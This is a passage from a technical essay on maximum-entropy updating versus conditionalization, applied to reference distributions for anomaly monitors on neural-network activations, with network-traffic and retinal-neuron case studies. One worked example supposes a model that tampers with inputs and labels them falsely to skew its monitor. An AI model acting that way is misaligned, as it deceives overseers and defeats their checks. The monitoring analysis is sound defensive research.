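These measures agree on simpler evidence. If Judy learned that the probability of Red was now 0.7, all four would lead her to spread the 0.7 over the two Red areas, and the remaining 0.3 over the two Blue ones, in the old proportions. This is Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. For a set of exclusive possibilities $Q_i$ that covers every case, it gives any proposition $C$ the probability

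$$P_{\text{new}}(C) = \sum_i P_{\text{new}}(Q_i)\,P_{\text{old}}(C \mid Q_i)$$

Ordinary conditionalization is the special case in which one of the $Q_i$ becomes certain. We therefore can't use agreement with Jeffrey's rule to choose between the measures. As with the Rényi entropies, the answer depends on which measure we choose, and the evidence doesn't determine that choice.

### Treating the message as evidence

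Grove and Halpern think the problem arises when Judy treats the message as an instruction about what to believe. The officer was presumably trying to tell her something true, so they read the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, which Judy can conditionalize on if her space of possibilities is large enough.

To build that space, they let Judy consider every way in which headquarters might divide its probability among the four areas, and treat them all as equally likely. Headquarters' probability for Blue, $p$, then has the density $6p(1-p)$. Grove and Halpern prove that $p$ is independent of how headquarters divides Red, so learning the odds inside Red leaves this density unchanged. Judy trusts headquarters, and so adopts the average of what it might believe:

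$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 6p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{2}$$

The result is the popular answer, and it holds for any odds.

This result depends on several assumptions, which Grove and Halpern list. One is that headquarters would have reported the odds inside Red whatever it knew. Otherwise, its choice of message could itself be a clue. Also, more than one distribution over headquarters' beliefs can be called "uniform". Judy could have started with one uniform over the squares of the probabilities, just as a researcher can start with a distribution uniform over the cubes of the activations.

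In the limiting case, Grove and Halpern deny that the two messages are equivalent, and McCutcheon works out the difference within their model. If Judy learns that headquarters' conditional probability of the headquarters area, given Red, is almost 1, her probability of Blue stays at 1/2. If she learns that headquarters' probability of the Red Second Company area is almost 0, her probability of Blue rises to 2/3, because this message is also likely to be true when headquarters thinks the whole of Red improbable.

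This is consistent, but McCutcheon finds the model very unrealistic. In the model, headquarters' probability for Blue is over 390 times as likely to lie between 0.267 and 0.268 as below 0.001, although headquarters could easily have conclusive evidence that the platoon is in Red. The model also has no parameter for how much headquarters knows.

McCutcheon tried a different model, in which headquarters' probabilities wander at random as evidence comes in, like the chips in a four-player poker game. An area is ruled out when its player has no chips left. McCutcheon also takes the officer's uncertainty to mean that headquarters hasn't ruled out Blue. In one simulation, a report of 3:1 left Blue's probability at about 0.527, close to the relative entropy answer. In a longer one, where headquarters had gathered more evidence, it was about 0.492. The message can therefore raise or lower Blue's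 probability, depending on how much Judy thinks headquarters knows, and McCutcheon concludes that the problem has no canonical solution.

A counting argument that doesn't use entropy supports the direction of the MaxEnt answer, though not its exact figure. If we divide the four areas into equal numbers of tiny squares and consider every collection with three times as many squares from Red headquarters as from Red Second Company, about 55% of the squares in a typical collection are Blue. This share approaches 2/3 as the ratio of headquarters to Second Company squares grows. But the argument assumes that Judy should treat all such collections as equally likely, which seems no better founded than Grove and Halpern's uniform distribution over beliefs.

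McNamara (2024) uses another form of the larger-space strategy to defend the Bayesian update rules. The defense relies on a theory, largely inspired by van Fraassen's own earlier work, in which "if" sentences are true or false like other propositions.

### Holding the probability of Red fixed

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Judy needs no larger space of possibilities. She can apply Jeffrey's rule to Blue, Red headquarters and Red Second Company, with new probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. The 1/2 is an input, which Judy keeps because nothing she heard seems relevant to whether she is in Red. Adams conditioning, a rule the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed in 2005, builds in this invariance instead of requiring it as an input each time. Minimizing inverse relative entropy gives the same answer.

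Some critics accused Douven and Romeijn of begging the question, because one of their requirements is that the probability of Red stay unchanged. They replied that they were only reporting an intuition. That is reasonable, but they still have to deal with the limiting case, where intuition seems to favour conditionalization.

Their answer is an example about two friends, Sarah and Marian, who plan to have drinks at a hotel. Sarah thinks it might rain, but expects they could sit inside. Marian finds out that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they can't have drinks at the hotel if it rains. If Sarah simply conditionalized on "either it won't rain or we can't have drinks", her probability of rain would go down, even though a wedding booking is no reason to expect better weather.

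Eva and colleagues think Sarah can still conditionalize if she includes everything she has learned. Besides the conditional, she now knows that something independent of the weather will make the inside area unavailable if it rains. When she conditionalizes on both facts, the probability of rain does not change. Sarah's evidence therefore contains more than the conditional, so the example leaves open what Judy should do when the conditional is all she has learned.

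Douven and Romeijn accept that learning a conditional should sometimes change the probability of its "if" clause. In another of their examples, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but strongly doubts that he would shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate sensibly becomes less confident that Henry was the robber. To cover such cases, they attach weights to the possibilities, representing how reluctant a person is to change each probability. They grant that choosing the weights may be an art with no further rule to guide it.

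McCutcheon questions whether the popular answer, which holds the probability of Red fixed, is consistent. Suppose Judy's own headquarters has ruled out Red Second Company's area and nothing else. The officer could report that if Judy is in Red, she is certainly not in Second Company's area. Holding the probability of Red fixed then leaves Blue at 1/2. But the officer could instead report the same discovery by saying that if she isn't in the Red headquarters area, she is certainly not in Red Second Company's area. Holding the probability of the Red headquarters area at 1/4 then raises Blue to 3/4. The probability of Blue therefore depends on how the officer phrases the discovery. This is a serious objection to the popular answer in the limiting case, though it doesn't settle what Judy should do when the reported odds are 3:1.

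Eva and colleagues offer a more principled reason to prefer inverse relative entropy. They want an update rule that agrees with Jeffrey's rule and also minimizes expected inaccuracy, as judged from the old beliefs. One standard measure of inaccuracy is the surprise score that the new beliefs $q$ give to the true possibility. The average of this score under the old distribution $p$ differs from the inverse relative entropy only by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. For Judy, the part that depends on $r$ is

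$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln r - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r)$$

which is smallest at $r = 1/2$. Eva and colleagues show that, within the class of distances they consider, only inverse relative entropy meets both requirements.

The rule produces the sudden jump that van Fraassen wanted to avoid. The probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for all odds short of certainty, but at certainty Eva and colleagues conditionalize, and it rises to 2/3.

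Eva and colleagues also admit that the rule gives the wrong answer in some cases unless one interprets the evidence first. In their example, a scientist named Lena learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental result much more likely than she had thought. If she already expects that result, the hypothesis should become more probable. If she expects the opposite, it should become less probable, and if she has no view either way, its probability should stay the same. Before applying the rule, they therefore add a requirement that the probability rise, fall or stay fixed. But requiring a rise doesn't determine its size, and minimising inverse relative entropy without that requirement would leave the probability unchanged.

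The case where the probability stays fixed is more useful. Eva and colleagues prove that once Judy adds the constraint that Red has probability 1/2, every distance in their class gives the same answer. A defender of MaxEnt can then agree with the popular verdict, and the disagreement is about whether the message included that constraint. The officer admitted being uncertain, which is some evidence that it did.

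### Assuming that nothing relevant is missing

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, suggests instead that when Judy uses MaxEnt she is being charitable to the officer, by assuming that the report leaves out no relevant information. McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, disputes this reading after examining Vasudevan's example and a new one that favours Douven and Romeijn.

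If Vasudevan is right, the MaxEnt answer is defensible for someone who has a complete report, but much less so if the radio cut out partway through. It is a bad fit for a researcher who has worked out a few facts about a network and knows there are many more to find.

Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, argues that the rational response to this kind of information is generally a whole family of distributions, and extends the claim to every case traditionally handled by minimizing relative entropy. This seems to describe Judy's position best, because so much depends on what headquarters knew and how it chose its message. A detector built this way would give each observation a range of surprise scores, and would be useful only if the range was narrow. If a researcher knew only that some situation arises between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, observing it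 would score between 0.4 and 2 bits, which is easily narrow enough to be useful. With no limits on the frequency, the score could be anything from zero upwards.

### Ten features in one context

This worked example applies Judy's problem to activations and is not a published result. A network processes each input in one of two contexts, A or B, and one binary unit indicates which. The network also has ten other binary features. The researcher knows only that all ten take fixed values in context A.

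Before the researcher adds this constraint, the uniform distribution covers $2 \times 1{,}024 = 2{,}048$ states, and each context has probability 1/2. The constraint leaves one state in A and all 1,024 in B. MaxEnt makes these 1,025 states equally likely, so context A now has probability 1/1025. Judy's formula gives the same result, with $k = 10\ln 2$.

Suppose that A really occurs half the time. A detector that scores the network one step at a time, first the context and then the features, would produce these scores in bits:

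| Reference | Context | Score for the context | Score for the features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for A only | A | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Rule for A only | B | 0.001 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Rule for A, and A half the time | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule for A, and A half the time | B | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Entering context A adds about 10 bits of surprise, so a detector that raises an alarm whenever the context scores more than 5 bits will flag half of all normal inputs. A detector that uses only the total won't raise this false alarm, because the two contexts have the same total under the first reference. But that reference still describes normal behaviour badly, with an average total of 10 bits on normal inputs, against 6 for the reference with the correct frequency.

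The more the researcher learns about the network's behaviour in context A, the less probable that context becomes under the reference, even though the researcher has learned nothing about how often it occurs. With $m$ of the ten features fixed, context A has probability $1/(1+2^m)$. One fixed feature reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, two reduce it to 1/5, and five reduce it to 1/33. The effect doesn't require the values to be completely fixed. If each of the ten features independently takes its usual value 99% of the time in context A, the context still has a probability of only about 1/586.

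Inverse relative entropy would help with these nearly fixed features, since it would leave the context's probability at 1/2. But with perfectly fixed features the inverse relative entropy is infinite, and falling back to conditionalization gives 1/1025 again. The score of a common context would then depend heavily on whether the network breaks a rule once in a billion inputs or never, which would be odd.

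The simplest remedy is to add the missing constraint, which fixes the probability of context A. The effect then disappears, and the result of Eva and colleagues implies that it no longer matters which of their distances the researcher minimizes. For a fitted reference, the researcher can estimate this probability by counting trusted inputs. If 4,800 of 10,000 fall in context A, the probability is 0.48.

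A derived reference may not include the probability of the context. The network's weights can show that the ten features take certain values whenever the context unit is on, but how often that unit comes on also depends on the inputs. A researcher who builds the reference from separate rules of this kind would have to derive the frequency from a description of the inputs or measure it on the trusted set. Measuring is often sensible, but it makes the reference partly fitted, and rare contexts then have the same small-sample problem as the constraint rule. A legitimate context missing from the trusted set would get an infinite score when it first occurred.

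If the researcher holds every context at its starting probability, as Douven and Romeijn hold Red at 1/2, that probability can be far from the context's real frequency. Context A starts at 1/2 only because there are two labels, and its real frequency might be one in a thousand. The default can also contradict other facts. Suppose one of the ten features is always on in context A, but is on for only 10% of inputs overall. Context A then can't occur more than 10% of the time. This is like Kate's reasoning about Henry, where what she knows about the consequence limits how probable the "if" clause can be. With many rules and overlapping contexts, a researcher would have trouble finding all the places where a default of 1/2 was impossible.

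## Updating on evidence: where maximum entropy and conditionalization disagree

Judy Benjamin's message was hard to handle because it reported a conditional probability. Evidence is often simpler, as when we learn only that a die roll was odd. Even then, MaxEnt and conditionalization can give different answers, depending on what we do with the constraints we already had.

### The odd die

Suppose we know that a die averages 3.5. MaxEnt then gives each face a probability of 1/6. When we learn that a throw came out odd, conditionalization discards 2, 4 and 6 and gives the other faces a third each. These probabilities average 3, so the old constraint no longer holds. If we go back to MaxEnt and impose "odd" and "the average is 3.5" together, the probabilities have to tilt towards 5:

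| Procedure | 1 | 3 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on "odd" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Impose "odd" and the average together | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 3.5 |

The two rows describe different situations. In the first, the die averages 3.5 over all its throws, and this throw happened to be odd. If the die is fair, about 3,000 of 6,000 throws will be odd, and those will average about 3. In the second, every throw is odd and the average is still 3.5, as could happen with a die that has only 1s, 3s and 5s on its faces. Someone who hears about one odd throw of an ordinary die is in the first situation and should conditionalize.

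Minimizing relative entropy from the uniform distribution gives the same answer as conditionalization, provided that "odd" is the only constraint. P. M. Williams showed in 1980 that this holds whenever the evidence is an event. If an event $E$ is certain, the new distribution $p$ must be zero outside it, so

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{x\in E} p_x\ln\frac{p_x}{q_x} = D\big(p\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid E)\big) - \ln q(E)$$

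The last term doesn't depend on $p$, so the minimum is at $p = q(\cdot\mid E)$, which is the old distribution conditioned on $E$.

Caticha builds a combined rule on this result. It starts from a joint distribution over some data $x$ and an unknown parameter $\theta$, and minimizes relative entropy subject to whatever we learn about $x$. This gives Bayes' rule if we learn the exact value of $x$, and Jeffrey's rule if we learn only a new probability distribution for $x$. If we learn only the average of some function $f(x)$, the joint distribution gains a factor $e^{\lambda f(x)}$, as in ordinary MaxEnt.

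With the combined rule, we still have to decide which constraints remain in force. For the die, imposing the average of 3.5 first and "odd" second gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, while the opposite order gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments* (Giffin and Caticha, 2007) discusses when to process constraints in sequence and when to process them together, using two die problems that look alike but are very different. Here, the choice depends on whether the average of 3.5 still describes the throws we are considering once we know that they are odd.

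### The Friedman and Shimony theorem

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a more serious conflict in 1971, over what a person should believe before the evidence arrives. Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, trace it to the reflection requirement from the Judy Benjamin debate, that present probabilities should match the average of later ones. Friedman and Shimony showed that, for certain families of constraints on an average, MaxEnt users can meet this requirement only if they are already certain that the constraint will leave their probabilities unchanged. Shimony extended the result in 1973 to every variable with at least three distinct values.

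The proof is short for a variable that can be $-1$, 0 or 1. With no information, MaxEnt gives each value 1/3. If we then learn that the average is $m$, the probabilities become proportional to $1/r$, 1 and $r$, for some positive $r$ that depends on $m$. The probability of 0 is therefore

$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1 + r + 1/r}, \qquad r + \frac{1}{r} = 2 + \frac{(r-1)^2}{r} \ge 2$$

So $p_0$ is never more than 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when $r = 1$, which means $m = 0$. Solving for $r$ gives

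$$p_0(m) = \frac{\sqrt{4-3m^2}-1}{3}$$

This is 0.323 for an average of 0.2, 0.268 for 0.5 and zero for 1, and the sign of the average makes no difference.

Now suppose that the person has some probability distribution $\mu$ over the averages they might learn. The reflection requirement is

$$\int p_0(m)\,d\mu(m) = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \int \Big(\frac{1}{3} - p_0(m)\Big)\,d\mu(m) = 0$$

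The quantity in the second integral is never negative, so it can integrate to zero only if it is zero with probability 1. The person must therefore be certain that $m = 0$.

Someone about to measure an average is rarely certain of the result. If they think it will be either 0.5 or $-0.5$, they know they will soon give 0 a probability of 0.268, so it's hard to see why they should give it 1/3 now. This problem doesn't arise for a variable with only two values, because its average determines the whole distribution without MaxEnt.

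Gaifman and Vasudevan also put the point in terms of bets. In the example above, the person would pay 33 cents now for a ticket that pays a dollar if the value is 0, then sell it for 27 cents after learning the average. They would lose 6 cents whichever average they learned.

Gaifman and Vasudevan call an updating rule deceptive if some event loses probability whenever the evidence changes any probabilities. They consider this considerably worse than violating the reflection requirement. A person can escape Friedman and Shimony's argument by refusing to assign probabilities to constraints, but the charge of deception applies as long as they admit that the average might not be 0. MaxEnt isn't always deceptive in this sense. If the possible values are 0, 1 and 3, no single event always loses probability. But a person with uniform probabilities would be willing to swap two tickets on 0 and one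 on 3 for three tickets on 1, and any average that changed the probabilities would make that a bad trade. So the gap between the two faults may be smaller than Gaifman and Vasudevan suggest.

Their die example is more worrying for anyone choosing constraints. If the constraint is the average number of spots, MaxEnt never gives faces 2 to 5 a combined probability above 2/3. If we relabel the faces so that 1 and 6 become 3 and 4, and constrain the average of the new labels, MaxEnt never gives those four faces less than 2/3. We can therefore push their probability up or down by choosing which average to learn, before we know its value. A researcher can shift a reference distribution in the same way by choosing which function of the activations to average.

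### Are constraints events?

In *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"*, Tribus and Motroni (1972) replied that the 1971 result shows that MaxEnt is consistent with Bayes' rule. They argued that "the average is the one the uniform distribution has" means the same thing as "I have no reason to choose one value over another." In *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, Friedman (1973) answered that the two mean the same only to someone who already accepts MaxEnt, because the first is positive information about a system and the second is a statement of ignorance.

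Friedman also considered vaguer evidence, which only places the average between two limits. If the uniform distribution's average lies between them, MaxEnt keeps the uniform distribution. Otherwise, it sets the average to the nearer limit, and the middle value loses probability as before. The person would now have to be certain that the uniform distribution's average lies between the limits.

Jaynes replied that a constraint is a statement about a probability distribution, not an event, so it has no probability and there is nothing to average over. Gaifman and Vasudevan charitably read Jaynes as using MaxEnt only to choose a starting distribution, in cases where a scientist could judge that the constraints covered all the physical factors involved, and then conditionalizing. If the data revealed a missing constraint, as Wolf's throws did, Jaynes discarded the distribution and chose a new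 one. On this reading, MaxEnt never updates a distribution, so it doesn't conflict with conditionalization. The relabelled die also stops being a problem, because the number of spots affects a die's centre of gravity and arbitrary labels don't.

Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, similarly distinguishes updating one's beliefs from supposing that the chances were different. "Suppose this die averaged 4.5; what would the chance of a six be?" is a question about supposing. Skyrms finds MaxEnt a reasonable rule for supposing but an inadequate one for updating, because it fails the standards of coherence over time.

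Jaynes's reply is harder to use for activations, because the constraints usually come from measurements. A neuron averaging 0.5 over 10,000 trusted inputs is an event to which a researcher could have assigned a probability beforehand. Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in a paper also called *Updating Probabilities*, point out that minimizing relative entropy comes close to full conditionalization when the evidence is an average over a large sample. This is consistent with the theorem, because the calculation treats the observations as independent draws from the starting distribution. The law of large numbers then makes the person almost certain that the average will be near that distribution's mean, as the theorem requires. For the variable with values $-1$, 0 and 1, an average of 0.5 over 100 independent draws from the uniform distribution would be six standard deviations from the mean.

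Friedman had already objected to the assumption of independence. If a long run of observations strongly favours some values, we expect later observations to favour them too. A researcher who measures an average of 0.5 will think that the process isn't uniform, rather than that a uniform process has produced an extraordinary fluke. The large-sample result therefore shows that MaxEnt can approximate conditionalization well for a person whose beliefs few researchers would share.

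### When a quick update gives the right answer

Teddy Seidenfeld extended the criticism from averages to conditional probabilities. He proved that when a message specifies a conditional probability, MaxEnt lowers the probability of the "if" clause, as it did for Red in Judy Benjamin's problem. This happens for any starting distribution, unless the message changes nothing. It follows that ordinary conditionalization cannot reproduce the MaxEnt answers, even in a larger space of possibilities.

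Grünwald and Halpern ask more generally when updating on a small space of outcomes agrees with conditionalizing on a larger space that also includes what the person might have been told. Conditionalizing on the small space can fail too. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example with a fair die. Someone looks at the result and tells us that it is either between 1 and 4 or between 3 and 6, choosing at random if both are true. If they tell us "1 to 4", discarding 5 and 6 gives each remaining face probability 1/4. But they always give this message after a 1 or a 2, and only half the time after a 3 or a 4, so the correct probability of a 3 is 1/6.

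Conditionalizing on the small space is right only if the message is equally likely under every outcome that fits it. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It holds automatically if no outcome fits more than one possible message, as with "odd" and "even", but otherwise it is quite restrictive. Grünwald and Halpern derive a similar but stricter condition for Jeffrey's rule.

Their result for relative entropy is worse. They consider messages that give the probabilities of two overlapping events, and prove that if two such messages are possible, minimizing relative entropy can be right for both only if each reduces to a case of Jeffrey's rule, which almost none do.

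Suppose the starting distribution for two on-off neurons is uniform over their four joint states. A researcher is about to learn either that each neuron is on 70% of the time or that each is on 30%, with equal chances. After either report, MaxEnt makes the neurons independent, so the probability that both are on is 0.49 or 0.09. The average of these is 0.29, but the uniform distribution gives 0.25. A researcher who is unsure of the rates should already expect the neurons to be correlated, even though neither report includes a correlation. A derived reference that sets unknown correlations to zero will omit this one whenever the same uncertain quantity affects both rates.

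### A monitor that learns the task

This worked example applies these points to activations and is not a published result. A monitor tracks one activation in a model that translates half the time and does arithmetic the other half. On the trusted set, the activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 during translation, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 during arithmetic.

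The overall reference is a joint distribution over the task and the activation. It is constrained to match the frequency of each task, the mean activation in each task, and the mean squared activation over all inputs. MaxEnt then gives each task a Gaussian with the correct mean, but both Gaussians have variance $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$, because no constraint sets the spread for each task separately.

When the monitor learns the task, it can condition the overall reference on that fact, or it can use a Gaussian refitted to the trusted inputs from that task alone. The two methods give these surprise scores to two new inputs:

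| Task | Activation | Score after conditioning | Score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4 | 3.3 | 8.9 |
| Arithmetic | 16 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

With an alarm threshold of 5, the conditioned reference flags only the arithmetic input, and the refitted one flags only the translation input. Refitting is clearly better here because, if the activations within each task are Gaussian, about one arithmetic input in 22 lies as far out as this one, compared with about one translation input in 16,000.

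The fault in this example is in the overall reference, not in conditionalization. If we add each task's mean squared activation as a constraint, conditioning gives exactly the refitted Gaussians. On Gaifman and Vasudevan's reading of Jaynes, we should now discard the old distribution, because the trusted data show a difference in spread that it left out. Conditioning does have an advantage for rare tasks. If the trusted set had only five arithmetic inputs, a variance fitted to them would be very unreliable, and borrowing information from translation might introduce less error.

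A monitor could also make the same mistake as in the odd-die example by keeping the overall average of 5 as a constraint once the task is known to be translation. Typical translation inputs would then look unusually low. Refitting avoids this by replacing the overall average with the average for the task. For a fair die, the same step would replace 3.5 with 3, the average of the odd throws, and MaxEnt would then agree with conditionalization.

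How the monitor learns the task also matters. If a reliable source always gives it one of two exclusive labels, the condition for conditionalization holds automatically. If the labels can overlap, such as "involves code" and "involves arithmetic", the correct update also depends on how the source chooses when both apply. A label from the model itself could be worse. Suppose the model tampers with 1% of inputs in each task and labels all of those as translation, but labels the rest truthfully. Of 1,000 inputs, half of them translation, 505 will be labelled translation, and 10 of those will involve tampering. The tampering rate among inputs labelled translation is then almost 2%, whereas conditioning on the task being translation would give 1%.

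### Using the reference only to rank inputs

A defender of MaxEnt can avoid much of this by denying that the reference expresses anyone's beliefs. It is then just a formula for scoring inputs, much as it was a way of choosing codes in the worst-case argument. The researcher sets the alarm threshold using trusted inputs held out from fitting the reference. Nobody bets using the reference's probabilities, so Friedman and Shimony's argument no longer applies.

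This is a good reply as far as false alarms are concerned. Suppose the monitor flags any new input that scores higher than the tenth-highest of 999 held-out inputs. If the new input is normal and comes from the same source, all 1,000 inputs are interchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It lands in the top ten with probability 10/1,000, which gives a false alarm rate of 1%, or slightly less if there are ties. More generally, a threshold at the $k$-th highest of $n$ held-out scores gives a rate of at most $k/(n+1)$. This bound holds for any reference, even a badly wrong one.

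For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't extend to catching anomalies. A monitor that gave every input a random score would also have a false alarm rate of 1%, but it would catch only 1% of anomalies. Detection depends on how the reference ranks inputs, and therefore on the constraints. In the earlier example of two correlated neurons, leaving out the correlation made the innocent input rank as more anomalous than the suspicious one, and no threshold could have corrected that.

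The 1% is also an average over all normal inputs. With the conditioned reference and a single threshold, about 2% of normal arithmetic inputs would trigger false alarms, but almost no translation inputs would. Separate thresholds for the two tasks would fix this. They would also make the conditioned and refitted monitors identical in this example, because both rank inputs within a task by their distance from the task's average. With many activations, the monitors could still disagree, because the correlations between activations may differ between tasks and changing a threshold doesn't change how a monitor ranks inputs.

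Once the inputs change, new ones are no longer interchangeable with the held-out ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. If arithmetic grows from half of the inputs to 90%, the single threshold's false alarm rate rises from 1% to about 1.8%. A separate threshold for each task would handle that change, but not a change within a task. If users start asking harder arithmetic questions and the standard deviation in arithmetic rises from 3 to 4, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate will have a rate of about 5%.

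The monitor's operator would see alarms become five times as common in arithmetic and would have to work out whether the sums or the model had changed. The operator couldn't tell from the old held-out scores, which came only from the old sums. New trusted data would restore the guarantee, if the operator could establish that the model was behaving normally on the harder sums. A derived reference might help sooner, since the operator could recalculate the expected spread from the weights and a description of the new inputs. But that works only if the recalculated probabilities are accurate. The operator would then be relying on them as beliefs about normal behaviour, so the objections to MaxEnt as a guide to belief would apply again.

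## Network traffic and retinal neurons: two earlier trials

Long before anyone monitored language models, computer scientists used a MaxEnt reference to look for attacks in internet traffic, and neuroscientists used one to describe the ordinary activity of nerve cells. Both got good results, but under conditions that mostly don't hold when someone monitors thousands of activations.

### A baseline for internet traffic

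For *Detecting Anomalies in Network Traffic Using Maximum Entropy Estimation* (2005), Gu, McCallum and Towsley recorded an hour of traffic through the University of Massachusetts internet gateway each morning for a week in July 2004. They searched all seven hours by hand for attacks. They then removed the attacks from one hour, used it as the trusted set, and tested the detector on the other six.

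The detector sorts packets by protocol and destination port, which it reads from the packet header. Protocol gives four classes: UDP packets, SYN packets (which open a TCP connection), RST packets (which reset or reject one) and all other TCP packets. The destination port is a number that usually indicates the service, such as 80 for the web. The detector groups ports into 587 classes, most of which cover ten or a hundred neighbouring numbers. This makes $4 \times 587 = 2{,}348$ classes of packet.

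Each constraint fixes the share of packets with some property, such as being a SYN packet or going to port 80. There are 2,939 candidate properties, and an algorithm adds them one at a time, starting from a uniform distribution. If a property has share $a$ in the trusted traffic and share $b$ in the current reference, then constraining it, with the other multipliers held fixed, reduces the relative entropy from the traffic to the reference by

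$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For a property with a true share of 5% and a predicted share of 1%, the reduction in relative entropy is 0.041 nats. The algorithm adds the property with the largest reduction, readjusts all the multipliers and repeats. It stopped when the remaining relative entropy fell below 0.01, after 362 constraints. The first five were TCP, port 80, the ports above 49151, and two port ranges popular with file-sharing programs.

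The algorithm is a practical way to choose constraints without knowing the anomaly, as Jaynes did for Wolf's die. But it only selects from a fixed list, and this list contained nothing about which machine a packet was going to.

Gu and colleagues had enough data to estimate the distribution by counting packets, so they hardly needed MaxEnt to fill gaps in their knowledge. They kept 52 bytes of each packet, so a weekday hour of 3 to 4 gigabytes must have held roughly 60 to 75 million packets, an average of about 25,000 or more per class. MaxEnt gave them nearly the same distribution with 362 constraints instead of 2,348 frequencies.

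### Scoring a crowd of packets

Every second, the detector measures the share $\tilde p_x$ of each class in the new traffic and compares it with the reference share $p_x$:

$$\tilde p_x \ln\frac{\tilde p_x}{p_x}$$

The sum of these terms over all classes is the relative entropy from the new traffic to the reference. The detector raises an alarm if the term for any one class exceeds 0.01 in more than 30 of 60 seconds, and it reports that class. A class that grows from 0.1% of packets to 1% has a term of 0.023, which is above the threshold. A single packet from a class with a reference probability of one in a million has a surprise score of 13.8, but among the 17,000 or so packets that arrive in a second, its class gets a term of only about 0.0002, so one strange packet will never set off the alarm.

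Relative entropy also distinguishes the die that lands only on 4 and 5 from the MaxEnt die, which the average surprise score couldn't do. It equals that score minus the entropy of the new distribution, which is 0.92 nats for the first die and zero for the second. Computing it requires enough new observations to estimate their distribution, which a second of campus traffic provides but a single input to a neural network doesn't.

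### What the detector caught

Gu, McCallum and Towsley (2006) reported the tests more fully in a longer paper with the same title. The attacks were mainly port scans and SYN floods. In a port scan, an outsider sends SYN packets to the same port on many machines to see which respond. A SYN flood swamps one machine with connection requests. One port scan sent 107 packets a second for over seven minutes.

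For SYN packets, the detector found 71 of the 75 labelled anomalies in the six test hours and raised one false alarm, probably caused by a burst of file sharing. These results are excellent, but the detector raised many false alarms for other kinds of packet. Some came from surges in file sharing, some from people playing the game Quake II, and some from traffic that Gu and colleagues couldn't identify.

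The labels also favoured the detector. Gu and colleagues found the anomalies they labelled by looking among the busiest flows, machines and ports, and the detector responds to volume. When it flagged something they had overlooked, they looked again and sometimes added it to the labels, so it counted as a correct detection instead of a false alarm. They tried a standard forecasting method for comparison, but it worked poorly on a scale of seconds and they had no suitable data for longer periods. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether MaxEnt did better than a simpler method.

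Three of the four missed anomalies were slow or brief. A lower threshold would have caught more, at a price, as the results for 19 July show:

| Threshold | Anomalies found, of 16 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.002 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 14 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping the threshold at 0.01 and requiring fewer seconds above it caused fewer false alarms than changing the threshold. With 20 seconds instead of 30, the detector found all 16 and raised one false alarm.

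The fourth was a vertical scan, in which an outsider tried every port on a single machine. The scan spread its packets so thinly over the port classes that it hardly changed any class's share. As in the parity example, the reference lacked the constraint that the anomaly would have broken. Gu and colleagues suggest adding the destination address to the classes.

They also trained the detector without removing the attacks from the trusted hour, which included scans or floods at ten ports. It then found 27 of the 35 anomalies on the three test days they report, down from 34, with no more false alarms. The attacks were a small part of a very large sample, which probably helped limit the damage.

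### Pairwise models of the retina

For *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 cells in a salamander's retina as it responded to films of natural scenes. They divided time into 20-millisecond windows and assigned each cell $+1$ if it fired in a window and $-1$ if it didn't.

Most pairs of cells were only weakly correlated, with 90% of the correlations between $-0.02$ and 0.1. Even so, treating the cells as independent fails badly for the whole group. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, whereas independent cells would do so about once every three weeks.

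Schneidman and colleagues therefore constrained each cell's average and the average product of each pair. The MaxEnt distribution is then

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i\sigma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the state of cell $i$, and the multipliers $h_i$ and $J_{ij}$ make the averages match. Physicists know this as the Ising model of magnets. It is the on-off counterpart of the Gaussian, which has the same kinds of constraint. For ten cells it has 55 multipliers, and it assigns probabilities to 1,024 patterns.

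To measure its success, let $S_1$ be the entropy of the independent model, $S_2$ the entropy of the pairwise model and $S$ the entropy of the real activity. The difference $S_1 - S$ measures all the correlation in the group, whether it involves pairs, triples or more cells. The pairwise model captures the share

$$\frac{S_1 - S_2}{S_1 - S}$$

This was about 90% on average for groups of ten retinal cells, and over 95% for cortical cells grown in culture. The result held with different films and in guinea pigs.

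Schneidman and colleagues suggested that the brain might use a model of this kind to judge how surprising a new event is. They didn't test whether the model could recognize abnormal activity, and we can't tell from the 90% figure, because it weights each pattern by how often it occurs. Suppose a pattern turns up once in 1,000 windows and the model gives it a hundredth of its true probability. This error adds less than 0.005 nats to the relative entropy, but it raises the pattern's surprise score by 4.6. A model can therefore capture most of the correlation and still be quite wrong about the rare, normal patterns that cause false alarms.

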